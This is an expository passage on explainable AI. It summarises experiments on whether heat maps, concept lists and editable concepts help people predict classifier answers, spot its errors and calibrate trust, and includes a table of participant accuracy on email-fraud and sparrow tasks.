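Pictures can also hinder understanding. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which participants who saw heat maps that contained no information about the classifier predicted its answers less accurately than those who saw no explanation.

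### Spotting errors and making decisions

People who can predict a classifier's answers don't necessarily know when to disagree with them. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved logic puzzles with help from an AI that they knew was right about 76% of the time. They saw its answer first and then its explanation. Their accuracy improved after they saw the answer but did not improve further after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation.

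In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept lists in two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, eight of which a classifier had labelled correctly. Some participants had no help, and others saw only the classifier's label. The remaining groups also saw which of six concepts it had detected, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and one of these groups could correct the concepts and see whether the label changed.

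The table gives the percentage of participants' answers that were correct. The first three figures in the last column are calculated from the other sparrow results and could be off by about five percentage points because of rounding.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, classifier right | Sparrows, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 | 69 |
| Label | 81 | 79 | 85 | 55 |
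| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | 50 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

Both groups that saw concepts did better than people without help. But neither did significantly better overall than people who saw only the label, and both were only slightly more accurate than the classifier alone, which was right 80% of the time.

Concepts affected people's ability to spot errors differently in the two tasks. When the classifier misjudged an email, people with the fixed concept list were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. When it misjudged a sparrow, people with any kind of help seem to have done worse than those without, though these differences weren't statistically significant. The concept list may have made a wrong label more convincing.

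Editing helped some participants. About a third of those who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label. The people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, although excluding non-editors made no such difference for emails. Participants changed wrong concepts much more often than correct ones (33% against 5% for sparrows, and 22% against 9% for emails).

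Being able to edit the concepts raised people's confidence on the sparrow task compared with having no help. But in both experiments, people who did edit them rated the classifier lower than the label-only group did on whether it was better than a novice. Bogani and colleagues suggest that seeing inaccurate concepts may reduce trust. Lower trust may have been reasonable in their experiments, since one label in five was wrong.

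A concept list is only part of a logical explanation. It shows which predicates the classifier predicts to be true, but not how the classifier combines them into an answer, which it does here with a weighted sum. The sparrow task was also unusually favourable to concepts, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that showed all six features and checked the labels by hand instead of using the usual species-level ones.
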